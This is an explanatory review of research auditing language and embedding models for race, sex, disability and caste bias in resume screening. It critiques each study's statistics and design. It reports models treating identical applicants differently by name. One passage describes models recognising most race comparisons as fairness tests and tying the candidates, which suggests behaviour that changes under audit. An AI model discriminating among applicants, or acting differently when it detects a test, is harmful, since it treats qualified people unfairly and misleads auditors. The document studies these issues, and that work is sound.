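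sim(r, d) = (1/10) Σₜ (vᵣ · v_d,t)

where vᵣ is the resume's vector and v_d,t is the vector of the job description combined with one of ten instructions, such as "Given a job description, retrieve resumes that satisfy the requirements". They scaled all the vectors to length 1, so each product is a cosine similarity. Averaging over ten instructions makes the score less dependent on how any one of them is worded.

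The researchers checked the method by scoring the resumes without names. Resumes scored 0.0437 higher on average against job descriptions from their own occupation than against those from other occupations. The models could therefore tell accountants from designers. The main tests ranked people within an occupation, however, and this check doesn't show that the models could tell good accountants from mediocre ones.

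In those tests, Wilson and Caliskan selected the top 10% of resumes for each job description. There were 133 accountants' resumes, for example, which with 80 names each made 10,640 versions and a shortlist of 1,064. If names made no difference, about half of the shortlist would have White names. A chi-square test measures how surprising a departure from that would be:

χ² = (W − B)² / (W + B)

Here W and B are the numbers of shortlisted resumes with White and Black names. A value above 3.84 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Three models and nine occupations gave 27 tests for each comparison.

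| Comparison | Tests favoring first group | Tests favoring second group | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White vs. Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Men's vs. women's names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men vs. Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| White women vs. Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| White men vs. White women | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
| Black men vs. Black women | 14.8% | 66.7% | 18.5% |

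The 85.1% corresponds to 23 of the 27 tests. The 8.6% and 6.3% don't correspond to whole numbers of tests, and Wilson and Caliskan don't explain why. Together, they can account for at most four tests. Chance would produce one or two significant results in 27 tests, so it can't explain a pattern this lopsided.

Women's names did better than men's in some tests for engineers, although only 15% of US workers in that category are women, so the models did not simply reproduce the makeup of each occupation. Wilson and Caliskan suggest that the models treat White and male as defaults regardless of the job. Among the models tested, only E5 ever favored Black names over White ones, and only GritLM ever favored women's names over men's, so an employer could get a different bias by switching models.

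The models favored men's names in more tests than women's overall, but favored women's names in more tests when comparing only White names or only Black names. Wilson and Caliskan take such patterns as evidence that bias against a combination of race and sex is more than the sum of two separate biases. Each comparison also used a new pool with its own top 10%, which could shift some results. Neither point fully explains how men could lead overall while trailing within both races, so the claim that these models favored men is less secure than the claim about race.

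### Shares of tests and shares of applicants

The 85.1% figure is a share of tests, but it is easy to mistake for a share of applicants or decisions. Wilson's university announced that the models favored White-associated names "85% of the time" (University of Washington, 2024). Science News Explores' *AI job-screening tools are very prejudiced, study finds* reported that the models preferred men's names nearly 90% of the time, but they did so in 51.9% of tests. The writer may have subtracted the 11.1% of tests that favored women from 100%, which would count every test without a significant difference as favoring men.

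Black men's names made up a significantly smaller share of the shortlist than White men's names in every test. In 2025 Wilson and Caliskan summarized their finding by writing that, compared with White men's names, Black men's names "were selected 0% of the time". A reader could easily take this to mean that no Black man reached the shortlist.

The field experiment on employers shows how different the two kinds of figure can be. Employers treated the White and Black applicants differently in 157 of the ads, and they favored the White applicants in 111 of these, or 71%. In the same data, the callback rates were 9.65% for White applicants and 6.45% for Black applicants. Only the callback rates show how much an applicant's chances depended on the name.

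These tests were large enough to detect small gaps. On a single shortlist of 1,064 accountants, a split of 564 to 500 would be statistically significant, with an impact ratio of 0.89. If a test pools the shortlists for all 99 accounting job descriptions, it covers about 105,000 selections, and even a split of 50.3% to 49.7% would be significant, with an impact ratio of 0.99. The models could therefore favor White names in nearly every test and still satisfy the four-fifths rule each time, or they could violate it badly. Wilson and Caliskan chart the gaps in selection rates but don't give the numbers, so there is no figure to compare with the callback gaps for human employers.

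The 27 tests are also less independent than they look. All three models derive from the same language model, Mistral-7B, and SFR is a further-trained version of E5. Every test of White men against Black men used the same 40 names, so a quirk in how the models handle a few of those names could affect all 27. The uniform result is strong evidence about these names in these models, but weaker evidence about Black and White men in general.

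### Common names and rare names

Some first names appear far more often than others in the text that language models learn from. Wilson and Caliskan counted how often each name occurs in Dolma, a large open collection of such text. For the main tests, they chose White names about 5.5 times as frequent as the Black men's names, to match the approximate ratio of White to Black people in the United States. They then repeated the race comparison using the other 40 White names, which were about as frequent as the Black men's names.

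This reversed the result. Black names did better in 51.9% of the tests and White names in 22.2%. The Black names were the same as before, so the change must have come from the White names. The models ranked resumes with the names John or Sarah higher against the same Black names than resumes with the names Wilbert or Rebeca. The 2025 summary doesn't mention this reversal.

Name frequency doesn't explain all of the results, however. According to the name lists in the appendix, the median White name in the main tests appears about 10.1 million times in Dolma, compared with about 1.8 million for Black men's names and 0.5 million for Black women's. If the models only preferred common names, Black women's names should have done worst, but they usually beat Black men's names and lost to White women's in fewer than half of the tests.

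The frequency counts are also crude. "May" appears 281 million times, more often than "John", presumably because it is also a month, but the full name "May Williams" appears about 4,500 times, compared with about 643,000 for "John Williams". In the supposedly equal comparison, Black women's names were still only about a quarter as common as the White names.

Which set of White names is better depends on the question. To test whether a tool would harm real applicants, researchers should use names in the proportions found among real applicants. If a model marks down rare names and Black applicants have rarer names, they lose places even if race plays no other part in the score, and disparate impact law addresses that kind of loss. The first set comes closer to those proportions, but only roughly. A group that is 5.5 times as large won't have names 5.5 times as common if it also uses a wider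 variety of names. Drawing names at random from actual applications would be better.

The second set is the better starting point for testing whether a model responds to race itself, because it controls for name frequency. But White names as rare as Tyrone or Jermaine often differ in other ways. The list includes Ethel, Mildred, Ernie and Wilbert, which suggest an older applicant, and it classes Elmer as a woman's name. Some of the reversal may therefore reflect age or other associations. Matching names on age and class as well as frequency would make the comparison more convincing, although few names might qualify.

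Human employers seem less sensitive than the embedding models to the particular name. Kline and colleagues used about 500 full names for each combination of race and sex, and found no clear evidence that one first name did better than another within the same group. For the embedding models, the choice of names determined which race they favored. The preference for White names in 85.1% of tests therefore applies to one set of names, and a citation of it is incomplete without the reversal.

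### Shorter resumes

Wilson and Caliskan also ran the tests on resumes cut down to a name and an occupation title. The models then favored one sex in 85.2% of the tests, up from 63% with the full resumes. The share favoring women rose from 11.1% to 33.3%, while the share favoring men stayed at 51.9%. For race, the share of significant results hardly changed, but the share of tests favoring Black names rose from 8.6% to 33.3%, and the share favoring White names fell from 85.1% to 62.9%.

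Names should matter more here because these resumes leave out the jobs, skills and degrees that set one accountant apart from another. Without those details, the resumes in an occupation are nearly identical except for the name, so a small effect of the name can decide the ranking.

Something similar might happen to applicants with little work experience, whose resumes are short. The experiment doesn't show how much it would affect them, because even a school leaver's resume contains more than a name and a title. The original resumes averaged 1,154 tokens (words and word fragments). Wilson and Caliskan left realistic differences in length for later research.

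### A 2026 test for applicant tracking systems

Later researchers have automated the design and extended it beyond names. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), a team mostly from the staffing company ManpowerGroup, used language models to write resumes without any sign of the candidate's identity. The models then produced versions that kept the qualifications and added personal details signaling sex, North African origin, age, distance from the job, languages and disability.

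The design requires both qualified and unqualified candidates. If a tool unfairly raises one group's scores, some unqualified members of that group may be shortlisted, and a test with only qualified candidates could miss this.

Yashwant and colleagues tried the method on five jobs with 100 candidates each, comparing a baseline version of each candidate with nine variants. A language model condensed each resume into fields such as role, skills and education. An embedding model, which they had fine-tuned on pairs of jobs and resumes, then ranked the candidates by cosine similarity. They applied nine measures to the baseline and each variant, set the passing thresholds in advance, and adjusted for the number of statistical tests. Of the 90 results, 86 passed, four needed investigation and none failed.

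Average scores rose slightly in every variant, by 0.0013 to 0.0074. Candidates moved about four or five places on average in a ranking of 100, and between 84% and 92% of each top ten stayed in it. Three of the four flagged results concerned the general quality of the ranking, and one of those was for the baseline. The fourth was for a variant describing an older woman with a disability, in which candidates changed places slightly more than the threshold allowed.

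These results are less reassuring than they look because Yashwant and colleagues ranked each variant separately, so candidates with North African women's names competed only against each other. If the model had deducted the same number of points from all of them, their order would not have changed, and the model would still have passed every measure based on rank. The study also selected exactly ten out of 100 in each variant, so the selection rates were equal by design. Its "impact ratio" is the share of the baseline's top ten that stays in the top ten, which is different from the ratio in the US guidelines.

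The score changes show no uniform penalty. But real shortlists mix applicants from different groups, as Wilson and Caliskan's experiment did, and a small difference in scores could affect who is shortlisted if many candidates are close to the cutoff. Ranking all the variants together would have tested this directly.

The condensing step may also explain much of the result. The fields passed to the embedding model don't include a name, age or disability, so the model may never have received most of the details the experiment added. If a commercial tool works the same way, leaving out those fields is a safeguard, though proxies for those traits would remain in the work history. The result can't be extended to tools that embed the whole resume.

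The movement that did occur is also hard to explain. Most variants changed several traits at once, and some added English to the candidate's languages, which many employers would count as a qualification. The language model might also condense the same resume differently on a second attempt. Yashwant and colleagues ran the experiment only once, so they can't separate this noise from any effect of the personal details. They present the results as a worked example of the method and say the method needs repeated trials before anyone relies on it for legal purposes.

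## Name-swap experiments on chat models, 2023 to 2026

Embedding models only produce similarity scores, but chat models can be prompted to rank applicants, rate them or give a yes-or-no answer, and researchers have tested all three. Early tests produced conflicting results about which groups the models favored. In the largest test, most newer models showed the opposite bias from the oldest one.

### Early tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

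Three Bloomberg journalists, Leon Yin, Davey Alba and Leonardo Nicoletti, ran the best-known early test, which Yin described in a Chi Hack Night talk, *Auditing OpenAI's GPT for hiring bias* (2024). They put names typical of Black, White, Hispanic and Asian men and women on equally qualified resumes. Then they asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT at the time, to rank eight resumes for one of four jobs at Fortune 500 companies.

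In their own account, *Uncovering bias in two leading AI systems* (Online Journalism Awards), the reporters write that names distinctive of Asian women ranked first for a financial analyst job more than twice as often as names distinctive of Black men. For a human resources job, GPT favored women's names. No group was at a disadvantage for all four jobs.

In *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis*, a post for the interview-practice company interviewing.io, Lerner used Bloomberg's published counts to test whether chance could explain the differences. With about 1,000 rankings per job, an unbiased model would put each of the eight groups first about 125 times. GPT-3.5's deviations were statistically significant for financial analysts and human resources specialists, but not for software engineers or retail managers. GPT-4's were not significant for any job, although the result for human resources specialists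 was close to significant (p = 0.06).

Lerner concluded that "ChatGPT isn't racist", which is too strong. Two of the four GPT-3.5 results were far beyond chance, and a test of this size misses moderate bias, because even an unbiased model could easily give a group between 10.5% and 14.5% of first places. Lerner also calculated that Black applicants lost about 1.5 percentage points in Bloomberg's data, compared with 2.1 points in the large field experiment on employers, and took this to mean that GPT was less biased than human recruiters. But if the 1.5 points come off an expected 12.5%, the relative loss is 12%, compared with only 8% for the 2.1 points off employers' 25.1%.

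*Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two early studies of the same version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive gender and racial bias in resume screening, and the other found neither.

### A CV with disability-related awards

Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, tested GPT-4 with the real CV of one of the researchers, a disabled graduate student in computer science. They made enhanced versions by adding four disability-related items: a leadership award, a scholarship, a panel appearance and membership of a student organization. GPT-4 then ranked each enhanced CV against the original for a student research job at a software company.

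The enhanced CV had everything in the original and more, so it should have come first every time, but it did so in only 15 of 60 trials.

| Disability named in the added items | First place with GPT-4 | First place with custom instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Unspecified disability | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Blindness | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Depression | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
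| Deafness | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Autism | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

GPT-4's explanations sometimes contradicted the CV. It described the autism version as putting less emphasis on leadership, even though that version had the extra leadership award. It also described the candidate's research as narrow or focused on disability when only the awards and activities had changed.

The right-hand column shows results for a custom version of GPT-4 that Glazko and colleagues had instructed to avoid ableism and advocate for inclusive hiring. It ranked the enhanced CV first in 37 of 60 trials. A few sentences of instructions produced this large improvement, but they did not improve the results for depression.

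The two CVs differed in content, so this wasn't a name-swap experiment. GPT-4 might have ranked one lower because of advocacy work rather than disability. Glazko and colleagues partly addressed this by checking that extra awards unrelated to disability did not lower a CV's rank. The test used one CV, one job and ten trials per condition, so it shows that the fault exists but not how often it would affect real applicants. GPT-4's rankings were also somewhat erratic, as it declared a tie in only seven of ten comparisons between identical copies of the CV.

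### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran the largest comparison across models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. They tested 14 models that eight providers released between May 2023 and April 2026, using 6,006 entry-level US job postings. The employers matched those in Kline and colleagues' field experiment. The researchers invented four pairs of applicants for each posting, 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had distinctively Black first and last names and the other had distinctively White ones.

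Each prompt presented one applicant, along with the employer's name, the job title, the location and the posting date. It instructed the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to give the applicant a phone screen. The applicants weren't competing, so the model could accept or reject both members of a pair.

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, advanced 91% of the applicants. It advanced both members of about 21,000 pairs and neither member of about 1,500. In 953 pairs it advanced only the applicant with the White name, and in 443 only the applicant with the Black name.

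Only those last two numbers, b = 953 and c = 443, affect the gap. A pair in which both applicants advance adds one callback to each group, and a pair in which neither advances adds none, so these pairs cancel out when one rate is subtracted from the other:

gap = (b − c) / n = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

McNemar's test asks whether chance could produce such a lopsided split. If names made no systematic difference, each of the 1,396 discordant pairs (those with different answers) would be equally likely to favor either applicant, like a coin toss, and about 698 would go each way. The test statistic is

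χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Subtracting 1 makes a small correction because counts are whole numbers. The threshold is 3.84, as in the chi-square test of the embedding models, so a result of 186 is very unlikely to be due to chance. An ordinary comparison of two selection rates would treat the applicants as 48,048 unrelated people and give an equivalent figure of about 66. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because it removes differences between jobs and between work histories.

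The four pairs for a posting share an employer and a job title, so they aren't fully independent. Gao and colleagues therefore also resampled whole postings, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

They repeated the experiment with men's and women's names, using 48,048 pairs and 13 of the models. In the table, a positive gap favors White or men's names and a negative gap favors Black or women's names.

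| Model | Release | Race gap (points) | Pairs favoring White / Black name | Sex gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | 953 / 443 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | −0.35 | 1,099 / 1,183 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | −0.61 | 381 / 527 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jul 2024 | −3.01 | 1,460 / 2,183 | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2024 | −0.70 | 404 / 571 | −0.41 |
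| Llama-3.3-70B | Nov 2024 | −0.16 | 428 / 467 | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Jun 2025 | −0.37 | 926 / 1,016 | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | −0.16 | 1,382 / 1,421 | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | −1.04 | 985 / 1,234 | −2.12 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | Nov 2025 | −0.40 | 786 / 881 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Feb 2026 | −1.04 | 543 / 792 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | −0.14 | 871 / 904 | +0.11 |
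| Gemma-4-31B | Mar 2026 | −0.67 | 193 / 354 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | −1.60 | 511 / 895 | −0.67 |

The release dates come from the paper. The date for Claude Haiku 4.5 looks a year too early, but correcting it would not change the pattern.

None of the 13 later models significantly favored White names. Nine significantly favored Black names, or seven after a correction for the number of models tested. GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-oss-120b, the larger Llama model and Claude 3 Haiku showed no significant gap. Ten of the 12 later models tested for sex bias favored women, and Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-5.4-mini showed no gap. *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) had earlier found that seven of ten models were significantly biased against men in at least one industry, most of all in healthcare.

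The later models are still unfair, even though the direction of the bias has reversed. A tool that advances a Black applicant and rejects a White one with an identical resume is treating equally qualified people differently, as GPT-3.5-turbo did when it favored White applicants. Gao and colleagues say the same.

### How large the gaps are

GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 percentage points is almost the same as the raw gap that Kline and colleagues found among human employers, but it is smaller relative to the share of applicants who succeeded. The model advanced 91% of applicants, while employers contacted about a quarter, so the impact ratio was about 0.98 for the model and 0.92 for the employers. The model's bias seems larger when measured by rejections, since it turned down about 10% of applicants with Black names and 8% of those with White names.

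GPT-3.5-turbo advanced nine in ten applicants, and nobody knows how large its gap between names would have been if it had been as selective as an employer. The other models' callback rates ranged from 13% to 81%, so differences in their gaps reflect how selective they were as well as how much names affected their decisions.

Only one result, from Claude 3 Haiku, falls below the four-fifths threshold. The model advanced about 25% of applicants overall, and its 5.80-point gap implies rates of roughly 22% for men and 28% for women, an impact ratio of 0.79. Every other gap in the table gives a ratio above 0.9, though gaps that small could still lead a large employer to turn away many people.

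Names can also affect a model's decisions when the gap is zero. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers to the two applicants in 1,775 pairs, more than GPT-3.5-turbo's 1,396, but the differences went in each direction about equally often. That balance closes the gap without helping an applicant who is rejected while an otherwise identical one advances.

Some of those 1,775 differences may have nothing to do with names. Gao and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero and treated the answers as deterministic, but a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at that setting. Sending each applicant twice under the same name would have shown how many answers change even when the name doesn't, and subtracting that number would leave the effect of the names.

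GPT-oss-120b advanced 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the sex test, although the instructions were the same and the applicants were built in the same way. Gao and colleagues don't explain the difference.

The experiment's other limits mostly concern how well its results generalize. The jobs were all entry-level, and the models received a job title but no description of the duties, so they had little to judge besides a tidy invented profile. Many of the models were small, cheap versions such as "mini" and "flash". Gao and colleagues also switched off reasoning in the GPT-5 family, so GPT-5.4-mini answered without working through the application first. An employer who leaves reasoning on could get a different result.

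### Conflicting results for GPT-3.5

The claim of a reversal depends on the one model from 2023, and other researchers got different results from GPT-3.5.

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented resumes from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew work experience, education and skills at random from real-world distributions and assigned names at random. Compared with resumes with White men's names, those with Black women's names scored 0.379 points higher, those with White women's names 0.223 points higher and those with Black men's names 0.303 points lower.

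These small differences can affect who passes a cutoff because GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five. An average loss of 0.3 points on the 100-point scale can mean that about 6% of Black men's resumes dropped by five points. With a cutoff of 80, which about 35% of all applicants reached, Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass than similar White men. White women were 1.4 points more likely to pass, and Black women 1.7 points. The impact ratio for Black men compared with White men is about 0.96.

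Black men scored 0.303 points below White men, but Black women scored 0.156 points above White women. Combining men and women hides most of this difference, leaving an average race gap of 0.074 points that was not significant at the usual level. Gao and colleagues report only a combined race gap, so a model in their table could favor Black names overall and still penalize Black men.

An and colleagues later extended the test to four more models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Their VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five models scored women higher and most scored Black men lower than White men. These results agree with Gao and colleagues' findings on women in the newer models, but not with their findings on Black men.

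Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, used real applications instead of invented ones. They obtained resumes and interview videos from 801 people who had applied for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They changed names, pronouns and titles to make eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. Eight language models then summarized each applicant and gave a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

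The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones. GPT-3.5 was about average in this respect. Knowledge at Wharton reports that a later version of the study covered 11 models and had similar results.

| Test of GPT-3.5 | Output | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | Ranking of eight resumes | Varied by job | Varied by job |
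| An and colleagues | Score from 0 to 100 | Black men lower than White men, Black women higher than White women | Women higher |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Summary, then rating from 1 to 5 | Minority applicants higher | Women higher |
| Gao and colleagues | Yes or no | White names favored | Men favored |

OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5, so these researchers may have tested different ones. That could explain some of the conflict, but it can't explain every such conflict, because the two early studies had conflicting results for the same version.

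The wording of the prompt explains less than it first appears to. An and colleagues got similar results when they replaced a bare job title with a full job posting, with or without an equal-opportunity statement. Gaebler and colleagues reworded their prompt four times, dropped the summary, removed the interview transcripts and told GPT-3.5 to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines. They also replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia, and the pattern held in all of these tests.

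A more plausible reason for the disagreement is that the experiments asked for different kinds of answer. When 91% of applicants pass a yes-or-no question, the results show only how the model treats the weakest tenth, whereas an average score reflects everyone. GPT-3.5 could rate women slightly higher on average and still reject more women than men among the weakest applicants. But the experiments also used different names, jobs and applicants, and none tested the same applicants with both kinds of question. The cause of the disagreement is therefore unknown, which makes GPT-3.5 an unreliable starting point for a trend.

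### Scores and rankings from the same models

Wen, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRE*, compared models' scores with their rankings. They took real resumes from ten fields and changed names or activities to suggest a race or sex. Five models scored each resume separately, then ranked small groups with one resume for each race or one for each sex.

The same model could score two groups almost equally but rank them differently. GPT-4o-mini gave Black and Native American applicants average scores of 4.42 and 4.43. When it ranked five applicants from first to fifth, the Black applicant's average place was 1.7 and the Native American applicant's was 4.3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for White and Black applicants differed by only 0.02, but their average places were 2.0 and 2.9.

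When ranking one man and one woman, Claude 3.5 Sonnet put the man first 89% of the time, giving men an average rank of 1.11 and women 1.89. GPT-4o-mini put the woman first 75% of the time. However, An and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave women higher scores than men.

When a model has to rank resumes, even a tiny preference can consistently decide which one comes first, so results like these may not contradict each other. But the rankings are hard to interpret. Wen and colleagues made the competing resumes from different originals, so some applicants may have ranked higher because they were better qualified. The order of the resumes can also affect a model's choice.

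Llama 3.3 70B scored Asian applicants 0.36 points below the unedited resumes and White applicants 0.30 points below them. Wen and colleagues describe the drop for Asian applicants as a strong bias, but most of it must come from the editing, since the two groups differ by only about 0.06 points.

### Caste and ethnicity in an Indian audit

Nearly all of these experiments used American categories, but *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four open-weight models on resumes for 14 jobs in India. It used 80 versions of each resume to compare surnames associated with Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that India's constitution protects, against other surnames.

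Roy and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in scores or shortlisting, but some individual scores were far apart. When a resume for a software job lacked two required qualifications, GPT-OSS-120B gave it 55 points under the name "Pooja Nadar", whose surname is in the protected group, and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy". In another case, Nemotron-3-Ultra gave "Sneha Yadav", also in the protected group, 78 points and "Sneha Jha" 55. The researchers picked out these examples afterward, and some large differences will occur by chance among so many scores, so the examples justify further testing but are not evidence of caste bias.

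In a separate test, the researchers used 400 first names associated with White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian people. Nemotron-3-Ultra showed significant differences in 29 comparisons between groups, and the other three models showed none. Nemotron-3-Ultra gave the same orthopedic surgeon's resume a median score of 78 under Hispanic men's names and 85 under South Asian women's names.

GPT-OSS-120B showed no significant racial gap in this audit or in Gao and colleagues' experiment. DeepSeek V3.1 favored Black names by about one point in Gao and colleagues' experiment, but Roy and colleagues found no gap in the newer V4-Pro. The model may have changed, but the Indian audit could also easily have missed a gap that small, because it used far fewer names per resume than Gao and colleagues had pairs.

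Roy and colleagues also cite earlier Indian research with conflicting results. One study found that models shortlisted people with dominant-caste names more often, while another swapped names in interview transcripts and found no significant effect.

### Post-training as a possible cause

After training a language model to predict text, developers adjust its behavior using human feedback and other methods, partly to stop it from producing racist or sexist answers. This stage is called post-training. In the published version of *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues say the cause of the preference for women and minority applicants is unclear, but hypothesize that it is post-training. Gao and colleagues suggest that early models reproduced a pro-White pattern in their training text, that later post-training pushed models past neutral,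 and that better methods are now bringing them back toward neutral.

None of these studies tested this guess, though it is reasonable. The models in Gao and colleagues' panel also differ in size, training text and developer, and any of these could affect how they respond to names. Llama-3.1-8B favored Black names by 3.01 points and Llama-3.3-70B by 0.16 points, which was not significant, even though the same company released them four months apart.

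GLM-5.1, the newest model in the panel, has the second-largest preference for Black names, and Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, also from 2026, have significant ones. The evidence for a recent return to neutrality comes mainly from GPT-5.4-mini.

Gao and colleagues' main indirect evidence is that the race and sex gaps are correlated across models, as they would be if one adjustment had shifted both. The correlation in their table is about 0.3, but without GPT-3.5-turbo it is about −0.07 among the other 12 models, which is essentially zero. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, has by far the largest preference for women but no significant racial preference.

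Simple overcorrection also doesn't explain An and colleagues' findings, because it should have raised Black men's scores along with women's. An and colleagues suggest that the training text may overrepresent certain social views, and that developers' corrections may have overcompensated for some biases while introducing others. They also found that GPT-3.5 favored women more strongly, and penalized Black men less, when applicants came from California or New York rather than Florida, Georgia or Texas. The model might be picking up political associations with places, but five states are too few to tell.

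Some developers publish versions of a model from both before and after post-training, so researchers could test the effect of post-training directly. They could run the same pairs of applicants through both versions and compare how likely each is to answer "yes". If the earlier version favored White names and the later one favored Black names, post-training would have caused the reversal, at least in that model.

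## How the design of an audit can create or hide bias

Researchers have tested whether the kind of answer they ask for changes how biased a model appears. A benchmark on charitable aid found that models favored minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalized some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five current models and didn't find it. However, being listed first helped a candidate by 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of any demographic group. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance, but an audit that ignores order can be off by as much as the bias it is meant to measure.

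### Order and forced choice

Suppose a model compares two equally good resumes and picks the first one 70% of the time. If the auditor always lists the White applicant first, White applicants win 70% of the comparisons and Black applicants 30%, an impact ratio of 0.43. That looks like severe discrimination, although the names had no effect on the model's choices. If the auditor runs every pair in both orders, each group wins half the time and the ratio is 1.0. Shuffling the order at random also works in a large test, but in a small one, chance can put one group first more often. If White applicants come first in 58 of 100 pairs, the expected ratio is 0.88.

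In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models pairs of CVs for 70 professions, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and ran each pair twice, swapping the names the second time. Over about 30,700 choices, the models picked the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time. Twenty-one models significantly favored the first candidate, and one favored the second.

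Roy and colleagues found the opposite tendency in four newer open-weight models, which favored the second resume. Nemotron-3-Ultra picked the stronger of two resumes 58% more often when it came second, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so 45% more often. Both picked the stronger resume less than half the time when it came first. Because the direction of the bias differs between models, an auditor can't assume one direction and correct for it.

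Labels can cause the same problem. Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" for every man and "Candidate B" for every woman, so the models could not tell the candidates' sex. The models still chose Candidate A 52.3% of the time. An auditor who stopped there would have reported a small bias toward men. When Rozado alternated the labels between men and women, the gap disappeared.

Balancing the order of resumes keeps position from skewing an audit's results, but order can still affect how the tool treats real applicants. Each applicant appears in only one position, and if an employer feeds in resumes alphabetically by surname, some ethnic groups will tend to come earlier than others.

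Forbidding ties can also create an apparent disparity between groups. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao ran 41,717 comparisons under instructions that forbade ties, encouraged them or did neither. When the models had to choose, they overwhelmingly picked the first resume, and comparisons with Anglo applicants produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared one at least 94% of the time, and the apparent disparity disappeared.

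The forced choices also favored longer resumes. In the main comparison, the models chose between each resume and a copy without its final section on activities and interests. They chose the resume with the section 64.8% of the time when the section was culturally neutral, and between 58.8% and 63.4% of the time when it contained ethnic cues. Since all these rates exceed 50%, the models were mostly responding to the presence of the section. Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious and attribute it to position and format. But if the models also saw those pairs in both orders, position alone can't explain the ratio, so the content of the sections probably contributed.

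A tie option can hide bias as well. Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models four copies of one application under names associated with different races, and the models tied them every time. The models also tied every set in which only a hobby or neighborhood differed. The instructions allowed equal ranks for equal applications, so these ties don't show how the models treat race in particular. The models also seemed to detect the test. When asked an open-ended question about the purpose of the request, they described 89% of the race comparisons as tests of fairness or bias.

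Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this problem by spreading the names across applications of four quality levels. They rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each level and in each position. The models described only 2% of these sets as bias tests and never tied all the candidates. This design can measure a preference that identical resumes would hide.

*Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) describes a similar conflict among audits of decision models. One audit found no demographic effect in a model called Jev, partly because the model's answers went to a "don't know" option. Another found that removing the option to abstain led to confident, stereotyped choices.

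Forcing a model to choose between two candidates can create a preference or reveal an existing one. A placebo comparison, in which both names suggest the same race and gender, helps to distinguish the two. If a model splits 60 to 40 between two White men's names as often as between a White man's and a Black man's, race isn't the cause of the split.

In Rozado's study, forcing the models to choose between candidates magnified a very small preference for women. With the order of the candidates balanced, the models chose women 56.9% of the time, which gives men an impact ratio of 0.76. When the same models rated each CV separately from 1 to 10, women's advantage was negligible, and no individual model showed a significant gap. The 0.76 ratio is more relevant to an employer whose tool must choose between near-equals, while the ratings are a better guide if the tool passes everyone above a set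 score.

The other candidates in a prompt can also affect which one a model chooses. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between candidates with opposite strengths. For example, one nurse had three years of experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, while the other had six and three. Adding a third candidate with two years and five, who was worse than the first nurse on both counts, should not have affected the choice between the original two, but it made the models choose the first nurse more often. The effect appeared in all six occupations for GPT-3.5 and five of six for GPT-4, and warning the models about it didn't remove it. An audit that ranks several applicants at once should therefore give each group the same competitors.

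### Prompt and context

A model that looks fair with a short test prompt may behave differently with an employer's prompt. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real IT resumes under names associated with different races and sexes. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. With the short prompt, the gaps in interview rates between groups were close to zero.

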